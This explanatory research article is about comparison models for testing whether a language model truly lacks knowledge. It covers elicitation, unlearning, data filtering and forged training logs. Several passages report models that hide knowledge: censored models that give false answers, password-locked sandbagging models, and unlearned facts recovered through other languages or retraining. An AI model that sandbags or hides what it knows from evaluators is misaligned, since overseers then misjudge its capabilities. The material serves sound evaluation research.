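# Counterfactual training baselines for interpreting failed knowledge elicitation

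## Why a failed test for knowledge needs a comparison model

Counterfactual training baselines are language models that developers train for comparison. Two models go through the same training, except that the second model's training set omits one body of text. If the two then differ in which questions they can answer, the text is the likely reason. The idea comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. It is useful to anyone who has to show that a model lacks particular knowledge, such as how to grow a pathogen, a private person's address, or, in the most ambitious proposals, anything about human beings.

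Suppose an evaluator asks a model a hundred questions on a subject, and the model answers none of them correctly. The model may lack the knowledge. It may have the knowledge but suppress it, because later training taught it to refuse or to answer falsely. Or it may have the knowledge in a form that these questions don't elicit, in which case the test is too weak. The score is zero in all three cases, but the difference matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to release the model, because suppressed knowledge may come back with a new prompt or a little more training.

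Asking more questions gives a tighter bound on the model's success rate but does not rule out any of the three explanations. If the hundred questions are a random draw, zero successes put the model's true success rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence, for questions of that kind asked in that way. Many evaluations use too few questions to establish even this. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that several widely cited negative findings rest on too few trials for the policy claims that accompany them.

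Each explanation comes from how developers build a model. They first collect an immense quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and clean it. At this stage they also filter the text, which means dropping documents before training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists duplicates, harmful content and dangerous knowledge among what developers filter out. In pretraining, the long phase that follows, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across the whole collection and picks up most of its facts. Fine-tuning, a shorter phase of training on chosen examples, then turns the model into an assistant and teaches it, among other things, what to refuse.

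A developer who wants a model without some body of knowledge has two options. The developer can train a model without certain text, called the withheld data, and then describe this *restricted model* as lacking the knowledge in that text. Or the developer can take a model that has learned from the text and alter it to remove or suppress what it learned, which produces an *unlearned model*.

Suppression happens in real models. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Chinese models of the Qwen3 family 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refused, deflected or gave false answers, but occasionally gave correct ones. Fine-tuning the models on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects made truthful answers more common. Those examples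 contained none of the missing facts, so the facts must already have been in the models.

Ordinary questions also miss knowledge that nobody trained the model to hide. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly, two of them reversed. For example, a model may recall that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to say which band played its first gig there. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25–33%.

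A model encodes a fact in this sense if it answers correctly in one favourable setting, and knows the fact if it answers correctly in every setting tried. Neither definition is the single true one. Saying that a model knows a fact means that it answers correctly under a stated elicitation, which is any procedure for bringing out what a model knows. A claim that a model does not know a fact is therefore incomplete unless it also states the procedure used.

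### The ladder of elicitation

Stronger elicitation methods generally take more effort. The simplest is to ask the model a question, and even then the wording matters. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small Llama model forget 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster. After they applied RMU, a common unlearning method, direct questions recovered only one fact, or 4%. Adding indirect questions that never name the shuttle raised the figure to 80%, and adding reversed questions raised it to 100%. The last figure may overstate what the model remembered, because a reversed question supplies the fact and asks for the topic, such as "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" Only two shuttles were ever lost, so a model with no memory of the number 73 could still answer well.

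The next step is to include a few sample questions with good answers in the prompt, to show the model what kind of reply the evaluator wants. Casademunt and colleagues used sixteen examples on general subjects, and this was among their more reliable methods. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Prompting recovered the models' hidden abilities, at least on multiple-choice questions.

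Evaluators can also sample many answers to the same question, because the correct answer may be only slightly less likely than the model's top answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how often at least one of *k* sampled answers contains the correct information. Their tests included TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors who could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They compared the model trained on all the authors with one trained without the forget set (the authors to be removed), and with models that had unlearned those authors using methods including NPO and BLUR-NPO.

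| Model | One answer | Best of 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the authors | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| Trained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.622 |

A model that was never trained on those authors scores 0.622, so NPO's 0.745 doesn't mean that the model still holds three quarters of what it should have lost. With 128 attempts, a model can often guess an author's field or birthplace. The 0.622 is the floor, the score that a model reaches without having learned the data, and it rises as the elicitation gets stronger. Only the distance above the floor is evidence of leftover knowledge. BLUR-NPO scores below the floor, which suggests that the method steers the model away from the right answers or has damaged it more generally.

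Sampling can also miss knowledge that a model has. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models, and trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the models' internal activity. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Recognising a supplied answer is easier than producing it, but a model with no relevant knowledge should rarely manage even that.

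Translating a question changes it more than rewording does. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, used TOFU in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with extra versions of the Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters. Bilingual reviewers approved between 93% and 99% of the translations they sampled. The researchers removed a tenth of the invented authors from a model in one language, using a method that finds the directions in the model's weights that carry the target facts and subtracts them. Then they asked about the same authors in the other languages. They compared the result with a model trained only on the retain set, which contains everything except the removed authors. They counted forgetting as successful if a statistical test of the two models' preferences between right and wrong answers gave a p-value above 0.1, meaning that it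 detected no significant difference.

After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed in English (p = 0.257), Italian (0.249), Spanish (0.197) and Hindi in Latin letters (0.174), but failed in Hindi's own script (0.0396). After unlearning in native-script Hindi, it passed in that script (0.154) but clearly failed in English (0.00165) and Italian (below one in a million), so an evaluator who tested only in native-script Hindi would have reported success.

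These p-values show that two models differ, but not that the facts came back. After the English unlearning, the model's general performance in native-script Hindi dropped from 0.41 to 0.28, and that damage could also produce a difference. The pattern is not limited to one model, since the pair's larger study, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), found uneven transfer between languages across several model families. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by measuring the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. In one example, about the genre an invented author writes in, unlearning with questions in Latin-letter Hindi reduced that probability from 0.538 to under 0.001. For the same question in native script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955, so the fact was clearly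 still in the model.

The direction of transfer matters as well. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scored answers in ten languages by their word overlap with the truth. The model trained on the target facts averaged 0.766, and the model trained without them averaged 0.208. Applying one unlearning method in Bengali left a score of 0.519 in English, well above the average of the model trained without the facts. Applying it in English left a score of 0.009 in Bengali, far below that average. Much of this second drop probably reflects general damage to the model rather than forgetting of the target facts, because the method also cut the average score on facts it was supposed to preserve from 0.76 to a little over 0.2.

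Further training is the strongest method of elicitation. Fine-tuning on a small number of correct demonstrations can recover hidden abilities, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). But most of the evidence comes from models that researchers built to hide something, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that hidden abilities may be easier to recover from these models than from models that underperform without being built to. Also, if the demonstrations include the missing facts or closely related ones, the model may have learned its correct answers from the training, so evaluators have to compare how fast different models improve.

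### What went into the model and what comes out

There are two kinds of evidence about whether a model lacks some knowledge. Input evidence comes from the training set: which documents the developer collected, which ones the filter removed, and what a search of the rest finds. Output evidence comes from how the model behaves when tested. Developers who filter tend to have input evidence and outside evaluators tend to have output evidence, but each kind has a gap that the other does not fill.

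Filtering documents out of a model's training data does not guarantee that the model lacks the knowledge in them. Filters miss some documents, and the remaining text may imply what the removed text stated. Calderon and colleagues found a small group of facts that models could not supply from the original passage but did answer correctly when they reasoned step by step. The most likely causes are inference from other facts and educated guessing, though the passage test may also have missed some stored facts. Models can also use facts learned in one language to answer questions in another. Skow and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts in a single language, which raised the probability of the correct answer in that language by 0.82 on average. When the question was in another language and only the answer was in the original one, the gain was 0.47. A developer who removes a subject only from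 the English text may therefore leave a model that can answer many English questions about it.

Input evidence can mislead in the other direction too, because a model may retain nothing from a document in its training set. Calderon and colleagues found that smaller models could not reproduce some facts from Wikipedia, a source that developers are likely to favour, even when given the original passage.

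A model may have knowledge that a test fails to elicit. Each stronger elicitation method has found knowledge that a weaker one missed, and nobody has shown that any method is the strongest possible. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have found unsuspected abilities in models long after release. An evaluator who finds nothing therefore learns only that the method used did not elicit the knowledge.

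A comparison model combines the two kinds of evidence, because the experimenter controls the training data and measures the answers. For a restricted model, the natural comparison is an *exposed twin*, a model trained in the same way but with the withheld data included. The twin shows whether the test would have found the knowledge if training had put it there. Suppose the twin answers seventy of the hundred questions and the restricted model answers none. Then the questions can detect the knowledge, and the withheld data made the difference to the score. If the twin also answers none, the evaluator learns very little from the restricted model's zero, because the questions may be too hard or the data may never have taught the answers. Both models go through the same fine-tuning, so if it instilled a general habit of refusal, the twin would tend to refuse as well.

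An unlearned model poses another problem because it did see the data. A useful comparison is a *never-trained reference*, a model trained from scratch without the withheld data. Its results show how a model without the knowledge performs on this particular test, including how often it guesses correctly. Under the retrain-from-scratch standard, removal succeeds when nobody can distinguish the unlearned model from such a reference. However, Lizzo and Heck (2026), in their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, call retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions of parameters.

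The benchmarks above avoid the cost by fine-tuning a finished model on new facts, once with the forget set and once without. This works well enough for invented authors or events after the model's release, because the pretraining data cannot have contained them. It does not work for events like the Challenger disaster, which is mentioned throughout the pretraining data, so Peleg and colleagues could compare their unlearned models for that event only with the original model.

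Where both partners exist, they give a scale. Skow and colleagues define the residual access of an unlearned model as

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{never-trained}}}{p_{\text{exposed}} - p_{\text{never-trained}}}$$

where each *p* is a model's average probability for the correct answers. *R* is 0 for a model that behaves like the reference and 1 for one that behaves as if nobody had removed anything. The same arithmetic works on the sampling scores in the table. For NPO it gives about 0.31 with one answer and 0.47 with the best of 128, so heavier sampling does expose more leftover knowledge, though far less than the raw rise from 0.206 to 0.745 suggests. For BLUR-NPO it gives a negative number both times.

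## Stating the claim as a counterfactual about training data

The claim "The model does not know how to grow this pathogen" is hard to test because it doesn't specify the elicitation method, which texts could have taught the model, or what score would count as knowing. A developer who plans a comparison model has to settle all three. The claim then becomes the counterfactual that the model would have scored higher on this test if the same training had included these documents.

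Let *W* be the withheld data, *R* the retain set, and *A* the whole training procedure, including fine-tuning. Let *M*(*f*, *Q*) be the score of a model *f* on a set of questions *Q* under a stated elicitation. The quantity to measure is

$$\Delta(W,Q) = \mathbb{E}[M(A(R \cup W),Q)] - \mathbb{E}[M(A(R),Q)]$$

The first term is the exposed twin's score, and the second is the restricted model's score. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over repeated training runs, which differ because training involves chance. The formula combines ideas from research on unlearning, which tests whether an altered model matches one that never had the data, and research on memorization, which measures how much a particular document changed a model.

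### From retraining to approximate removal

The retrain-from-scratch standard goes back to 2015, when Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* set out what it would take for a learning system to forget. An example from their own lab shows how deleting data can leave its effects on a system in place. A lab member lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The lab member's phone kept showing him news about the programme even after he deleted the search record.

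Cao and Yang called unlearning complete if the unlearned system gives the same prediction as a retrained system on every possible input. In practice, they measured the percentage of test inputs on which the two agree. The predictions don't have to be correct, since two systems that make the same mistake still agree. An unlearned system can therefore meet the standard while correctly answering questions about the removed data, as long as the retrained system also answers them correctly.

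Their method suited systems that learn by counting. A simple malware detector might store how many malicious programs contain a certain feature. To forget one program, the operator subtracts it from the stored counts and recomputes the probabilities, which produces exactly the same model as retraining would. For one detector this took under a second, while retraining took more than a day. The updated system agreed with the retrained one 100% of the time for three of the four systems they tested and 99.4% of the time for the fourth, a spam filter.

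Neural networks have no such counts to adjust. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) observed that for many standard models, the only way to remove a person's data completely is to retrain on everything else. Retraining gives a slightly different model each time, so it is unclear which one the unlearned model should match. Cao and Yang accepted a match with any possible retrained system. Ginart and colleagues used a stricter definition, restated in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020), which requires the deletion procedure to produce the same distribution of models as training without the item.

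In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) kept this strict definition and looked for a way to retrain with less computation. Their method, SISA, splits the training data into shards, with each item in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each. The models vote on each answer. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before adding each one. To remove an item's influence, the developer goes back to the last copy saved before that item was added and retrains that one model from there without the item.

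SISA, with 20 shards of 50 slices each, handled eight deletion requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than full retraining, with a drop in accuracy of less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, although starting from an already trained model reduced the drop in accuracy. Because each model is trained on only a small part of the data, *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the result as an ensemble of weak learners.

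Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, instead relaxed the definition. Let *D* be the training set, *x* the item to remove and *U* the removal method. The method achieves ε-certified removal if, for every training set *D*, every item *x* in it and every set *T* of possible models,

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P(U(A(D),D,x) \in T)}{P(A(D \setminus x) \in T)} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

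The numerator is the probability of getting a model in *T* by training on everything and then removing *x*. The denominator is the probability of getting one by training without *x* from the start. When ε is 0, the two probabilities are equal, which retraining without *x* achieves trivially. When ε is 0.1, no kind of model is more than about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. If an inspector starts out thinking it equally likely that a model unlearned *x* or never saw it, then with ε at 0.1, no examination of the model can make the inspector more than 52.5% confident of either answer. With ε at 1, the limit is 73%. A looser version of the definition adds a second number, δ, which is roughly the probability that the bound fails.

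Even if an unlearned model's parameters are close to those of a retrained model, they can still reveal that the removed data was used in training. Guo and colleagues give an example in which each training item controls one weight of a simple linear model, and that weight is exactly zero only if the model was trained without the item. A removal method that shrinks the weight to 0.001 brings the parameters very close to the retrained ones, but anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that the item was in the training set.

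Guo and colleagues certify removal for linear classifiers, which are far simpler than language models. They correct the weights towards those that retraining would produce, and random noise added during the original training hides the remaining error. Methods like these help little with current language models. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer cannot convert a finished model such as Llama 3 into shards, and that nearly all methods with mathematical guarantees were designed for systems like classifiers, not for models that generate text.

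For language models, a more practical definition compares predictions. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, define the distance between an unlearned model θ<sub>u</sub> and a retrained model θ<sub>r</sub> over *m* test inputs as

$$d(\theta_u,\theta_r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert \mathrm{Pred}(\theta_u,x_i) - \mathrm{Pred}(\theta_r,x_i) \rVert^2$$

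Pred is the list of numbers that a model outputs for an input, such as a probability for each possible answer. The unlearned model satisfies *retrain equivalence* if *d*, the distance between predictions, is at most some chosen ε. This ε is unrelated to the ε of certified removal. Yu and colleagues also show that no method that uses only the forget set can reach retrain equivalence for every model, because the result of unlearning depends on the order of the earlier training stages.

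Averaging over test inputs can hide a large difference on the withheld data. For example, a test might have 1,000 yes-or-no questions, ten of them about the withheld data. The two models agree perfectly on the other 990. On the ten, the unlearned model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the retrained model gives it 0.1. Each of those ten questions adds 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 to the sum, so the average over all 1,000 is 0.0128. The average over just the ten is 1.28, out of a maximum of 2. By Cao and Yang's measure, the models agree 99% of the time. A claim of retrain equivalence therefore means little unless the developer also says which questions were in the test.

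### What a document adds to a model

The same comparison can be used to ask what a model gained from a single document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a document *x* as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S),x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S),x)]$$

Here *S* is a random subset of the training set. The first term is the average performance on *x* of models trained on subsets that include *x*, and the second is the average for models trained on subsets that leave it out. To measure performance, the researchers gave a model the true text up to each point in the document and counted how often its top guess for the next token (a word or piece of a word) was right.

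For each of three collections of text, they trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Roughly 100 models therefore trained on any given document and the other 300 did not, so the same 400 models could score every document. Using a single pair of models would have made the comparison too noisy.

Here is how the score works for three imaginary documents, with made-up accuracies:

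| Document | Accuracy when trained with it | Accuracy when trained without it | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A travel page saying that Paris is in France | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| A parish newsletter with the treasurer's phone number | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| A garbled table of figures | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The travel page scores zero because models trained without it still learned from thousands of other pages that Paris is in France. The garbled table also scores close to zero, but only because no model could learn it. The score measures what the document added, so a score near zero doesn't show whether the models learned the content. The two accuracies themselves do show this, and Zhang and colleagues call their sum the document's simplicity. Here it is 1.94 for the travel page and 0.11 for the table.

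The results for real documents were similar. An old announcement printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, and a news report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. A stock-market notice built from a template, with many near-copies in the collection, scored 0.04. Among documents with at least one near-copy, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39). In tests of whether a model can reproduce its training text, however, repetition makes reproduction more likely. Both findings can hold for the same document, because repetition helps the model learn the text but also means that it can do without any one copy.

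Evaluators usually ask a model questions about the withheld documents rather than test it on their exact text. Zhang and colleagues measure a quantity that fits this case, counterfactual influence, which is the change in performance on some other text when *x* is added to the training data. In their examples, it shrank quickly as the wording changed. A news article about a memoir by Benedict XVI had an influence of 0.165 on itself and 0.121 on an almost identical article from another site. An article about a turkey recall had an influence of 0.209 on itself but only 0.036 on a different report of the same recall. The models had about 112 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the researchers suspected that more capable models would transfer more between texts with the same meaning but different wording.

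The Δ at the start of this section is this influence measure, with a body of text replacing the one document and a set of questions replacing the other text. Its size depends heavily on what the developer puts into *W*. For a question about Paris, Δ is zero if *W* is one travel page but could be large if *W* is every page that connects Paris with France. A report that "removing the data made no difference" may mean only that the developer left other copies of the same information in the retain set.

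### Why the weights cannot show what the training data were

A developer may claim that certain documents played no part in a model's training. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that an outsider cannot check this claim by examining the weights, because training on entirely different data can lead to nearly the same weights.

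At each step, training takes a batch of examples, computes how each one would change the weights, and applies the average of those changes. Many different batches give almost the same average. Suppose the developer logs the weights and the batch at every step, and an auditor checks the log by recomputing the steps. A dishonest developer can leave the logged weights as they are and replace each batch that contains the unwanted item with another that would have had nearly the same effect. The log then describes a training run without the item, although the model hasn't changed. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

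They tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a step that had used the unwanted image, they drew many random batches without it and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the recomputed weights and the logged ones was about 10⁻⁶. When they drew the replacements from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the distance stayed below 10⁻⁴.

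Large batches make forging easier because their averages all approach the average of the whole data source. Thudi and colleagues used this to prove a theorem about a developer who can choose the batch size and keep collecting data from the same source. For any error tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that this developer can forge using data with no overlap at all. They concluded that a claim of removal can only be about the procedure the developer ran, and that outsiders must be able to audit that procedure.

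Later work disputes how easily a forger could escape detection. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing forging methods always leave some error, which an auditor who demands an exact match would catch. But the paper adds that honest developers would often fail such an audit, since different hardware gives slightly different results.

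*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) calculates how rare suitable replacements are. If each data point has *d* dimensions, the volume of points that match a given update to within ε shrinks at least as fast as ε<sup>(d−r)/2</sup>, where *r* counts certain directions in which the data can vary with little effect on the update. With *d* = 12 and *r* = 2, making ε ten times smaller makes this bound 100,000 times smaller. A forger would probably need very unusual data, which an auditor could look for with statistical tests. But the auditor has to see the training batches to run those tests, so the evidence still comes from the training process.

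Forging is less of a problem for claims about what a model knows than for claims about which documents it trained on. The replacement data in the theorem come from the same source as the original data, and the experiment replaced one handwritten digit with others. Neither result suggests that text without any virology could produce the weights of a model trained on virology papers. If two training sets did produce identical weights, the two models would give the same answers and know the same things. What a model knows depends on its weights, so an evaluator can investigate it by testing the model, whereas the list of documents it trained on is a fact about its history.

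### Information that no document contains

Even a perfect record of the training data would not list everything a model could learn from it. Bogen and colleagues distinguish *observed information*, which appears in the training data, from *latent information*, which does not appear there but which a model can derive from the patterns it has learned. For example, if one document says that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model could work out that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, even though no document says so. The most extreme cases of latent information are what they call higher-order concepts, such as "Spiderman", gravity or the ability to reason mathematically, which a model builds up from a great many documents.

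Retraining from scratch removes observed information precisely, because a developer can delete the documents that contain it from the training set. It may not remove latent information, which the model infers, because there is no document to delete. For this reason, Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard", the usual name for retraining from scratch, in quotation marks.

They also distinguish *removal*, which takes data out before training, from *output suppression*, which makes a model less likely to produce certain content. Suppression may involve further training, as with NPO, or a filter that checks answers before the user sees them. Most unlearning methods for generative models use suppression. It can work on latent information, which removal cannot target directly, but it may leave that information in the weights. Suppression doesn't satisfy a requirement to remove data, and removal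 doesn't guarantee that the content will never appear in an answer.

The distinction makes it harder to decide what belongs in *W*. To remove Spiderman from an image generator, a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of the character, but photographs of people in Spiderman costumes would remain. Deleting everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody wanted to remove. Bogen and colleagues describe a real case, CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training set has no copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Some personal photographs in the training set do show the character, and the model can still generate images of him. Whether it counts as a model trained without Mickey Mouse depends on whether *W* was supposed to include those photographs.

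### Three separate claims

A developer who says that a model "has no knowledge of" a subject because of how it was trained may mean any of three things.

| Claim | A testable version | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The data were absent | No document in *W*, and no copy of one, entered any stage of training | Training records and searches of the training set |
| The data made no difference | The model's score on *Q* is within a stated margin of the scores of models trained without *W* | Comparison models |
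| The knowledge is absent | Under a stated elicitation, the model does no better on *Q* than guessing | Tests of the model and of an exposed twin |

If the data were absent from training, they made no difference to the model. No other inference from one claim to another is safe. The travel page about Paris was in the training data but made no difference, and the models know where Paris is. The garbled table was also in the training data, but the models know nothing of its contents. A model that never saw a sentence placing Carlos in Philadelphia may still say that he will be there.

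An unlearned model can also lack the knowledge without matching a model that never had the data. The BLUR-NPO model, which scored below the floor on the invented authors, may be an example. Even if its low score reflects a real loss of knowledge, the model fails the retrain-from-scratch standard.

A developer who filters virology papers out of the training set and reports that the model does not know virology is making the claim in the third row of the table, but the filter's records support only the claim in the first row.

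## Building two models that differ only in the withheld data

The definition of Δ holds the training procedure fixed and varies only the data. But removing text from a training set also changes how long training lasts, which subjects it covers, or how often the remaining text is repeated. Unless the design of the pair controls these side effects, Δ includes them along with the effect of the withheld data.

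### Documents, tokens or matching phrases

The experimenter must first choose what unit of text to remove. The simplest rule deletes any passage that shares an *n*-gram, a run of *n* tokens, with a target text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) tested this rule on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers collected passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted every overlapping training sequence, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed some of the passages. Shorter matching pieces of some had stayed in the training set, and others were so predictable that a model could complete them without having read them. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment in *Train Once, Answer All*, and their model completed 74.4% of the sequences without having seen them verbatim. Phrase matching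 also misses paraphrases and translations, so it suits claims about a particular text better than claims about a subject.

To withhold a subject, developers usually train a classifier, a small model that scores text by topic. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used classifiers to compare removing whole documents with removing single tokens. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They withheld medicine and tried to preserve biology. Their definition of medicine included virology, neurology and human physiology but left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy.

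About 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, while in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The remaining 40% or so contained a small amount of medical text, which a document filter must either leave in or remove along with a lot of non-medical text. The document filter flagged 18% of documents, and only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

Token filtering can use loss masking or removal. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the *loss*, a penalty for predicting the next token poorly. *Loss masking* drops the penalty for medical tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict them but still uses them as context. For example, if the filter masks "catheter" in "The nurse checked the catheter before the train reached Leeds," the model still uses that word when it predicts "before the train". It can therefore learn something about how the word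 is used, so a developer who relies on masking can't claim that the data were absent from training. *Removal* replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads the word, but this makes the sentence less coherent.

After training their largest models as chatbots, Rathi and Radford asked them how adults usually get botulism. The unfiltered model named contaminated food. The document-filtered model also attributed it to food, but named the wrong microbes, such as *Salmonella*. The model trained with loss masking suggested bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one trained with removal described a cell dividing.

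To compare the methods with one number, they calculated a *compute slowdown*:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}, \qquad \text{where } L_b(C_b) = L_f(C_f)$$

Here *C*<sub>f</sub> is the computation used to train the filtered model, and *L*<sub>f</sub> is its loss on medical articles. *C*<sub>b</sub> is the computation at which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss, estimated by interpolating between unfiltered models of different sizes. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal, so the token-removal model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. For both methods, the slowdown grew with model size.

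These ratios correspond to much smaller differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If loss fell with the 0.05th power of computation, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown a loss 19% higher. The 7,000-fold figure is also less certain than the 30-fold one. If training text grows in proportion to model size, computation rises only about 900-fold between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure probably required extending the unfiltered curve below the smallest of those models. The slowdown is also based on text prediction, which is a more sensitive test than an exam. On two sets of medical exam questions, the document-filtered and token-filtered models all scored near chance.

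Rathi and Radford found that token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same damage to medicine. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used the same design with models of up to a billion parameters, but its largest models showed little of this advantage on exam questions. Document filtering raised the loss on correct answers by 1.27 in medicine and 0.44 in biology, while token removal raised it by 3.04 and 1.01, so the increase in biology was about a third of that in medicine with either method. An experimenter who wants to claim that a model lacks medicine but knows biology should therefore test it on both subjects.

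Experimenters must also decide where to draw the boundary of the withheld data, and one way to do this is to try several boundaries. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences instead of sentences. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans. Wider ones removed proteins from viruses that infect any animal, plant or other complex organism, then from all viruses. The widest also removed close relatives of viral proteins found outside viruses, which can teach a model much the same patterns, as a paraphrase can in ordinary text. Each filter removes everything the narrower ones do, so the experimenter can see how much a result depends on where the boundary lies. They also dropped test sequences that nearly duplicated something in the training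 set, so that a model could not score well just by having seen a near-copy.

### Filling the gap

Suppose an experimenter withholds 20 billion tokens from a training set of 100 billion. The exposed model trains on the full set, which leaves the restricted model 20 billion tokens short. Every way of handling that shortfall introduces another difference between the two models.

| What the restricted model trains on | What stays equal | What changes |
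|---|---|---|
| The 80 billion tokens, once | Each retained document appears once | The run is a fifth shorter |
| The 80 billion, with 20 billion of them a second time | Length of the run | A quarter of the retained text appears twice |
| The 80 billion, plus 20 billion of new text on unrelated subjects | Length and repetition | The model learns things its twin never saw, and the subject mix shifts |
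| The 80 billion, plus 20 billion of new text on neighbouring subjects | Length, repetition and roughly the subject mix | The new text may teach some of what the experimenter withheld |

A shorter run can leave the restricted model slightly worse at everything, and an evaluator could mistake this for missing knowledge. Keeping the length equal can instead make the restricted model better at some of the remaining subjects. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models of 254 million parameters for the same number of steps on the English Wikipedia, with and without its biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. The filtered models finished with a lower loss on culture, geography and history than the unfiltered one, because they had spent more of their training on those subjects. But the model trained without biology did worse than the unfiltered model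 on medicine, chemistry and the environment, because the biology articles also helped with these related subjects.

Developers can combine remedies. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, repeated a little of the retained text in the main phase of training and used approved scientific text to replace documents removed from the final phase.

Replacing text in place gives the closest match between the two models. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, replacing 3.7 billion of them (1.8%) with material for ten experiments, such as texts about invented people and answers to benchmark questions. The remaining data stayed in its original order, and the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each weight update, matched for the first 90,000 of 100,000 steps. The two models' training losses rose and fell together from batch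 to batch. On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, the original model scored 55.51% and the retrained model 55.15%. Because the models match so closely, a large difference between them on the altered material is hard to attribute to anything other than the replaced text.

This works well for a small body of text, but an experimenter who withholds a fifth of the training set will struggle to find enough equally good replacement text that teaches none of the same things. To test how much the filling matters, the experimenter can train a third model, removing the same amount of unrelated text at random from the retain set and filling that gap in the same way. If this model performs like the exposed twin on questions about the withheld data, the filling did not cause the restricted model's lower score.

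### What the filter misses

Developers usually describe a filter by its *recall*, the share of target documents that it removes, and its *precision*, the share of removed documents that really were targets. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology with 98% recall and 44% precision, which removed just over 8% of the training data. Suppose that a filter with these figures runs on 100 million documents and removes 8 million:

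- 44% of the 8 million, or 3.52 million, are real targets, and the other 4.48 million are false alarms.
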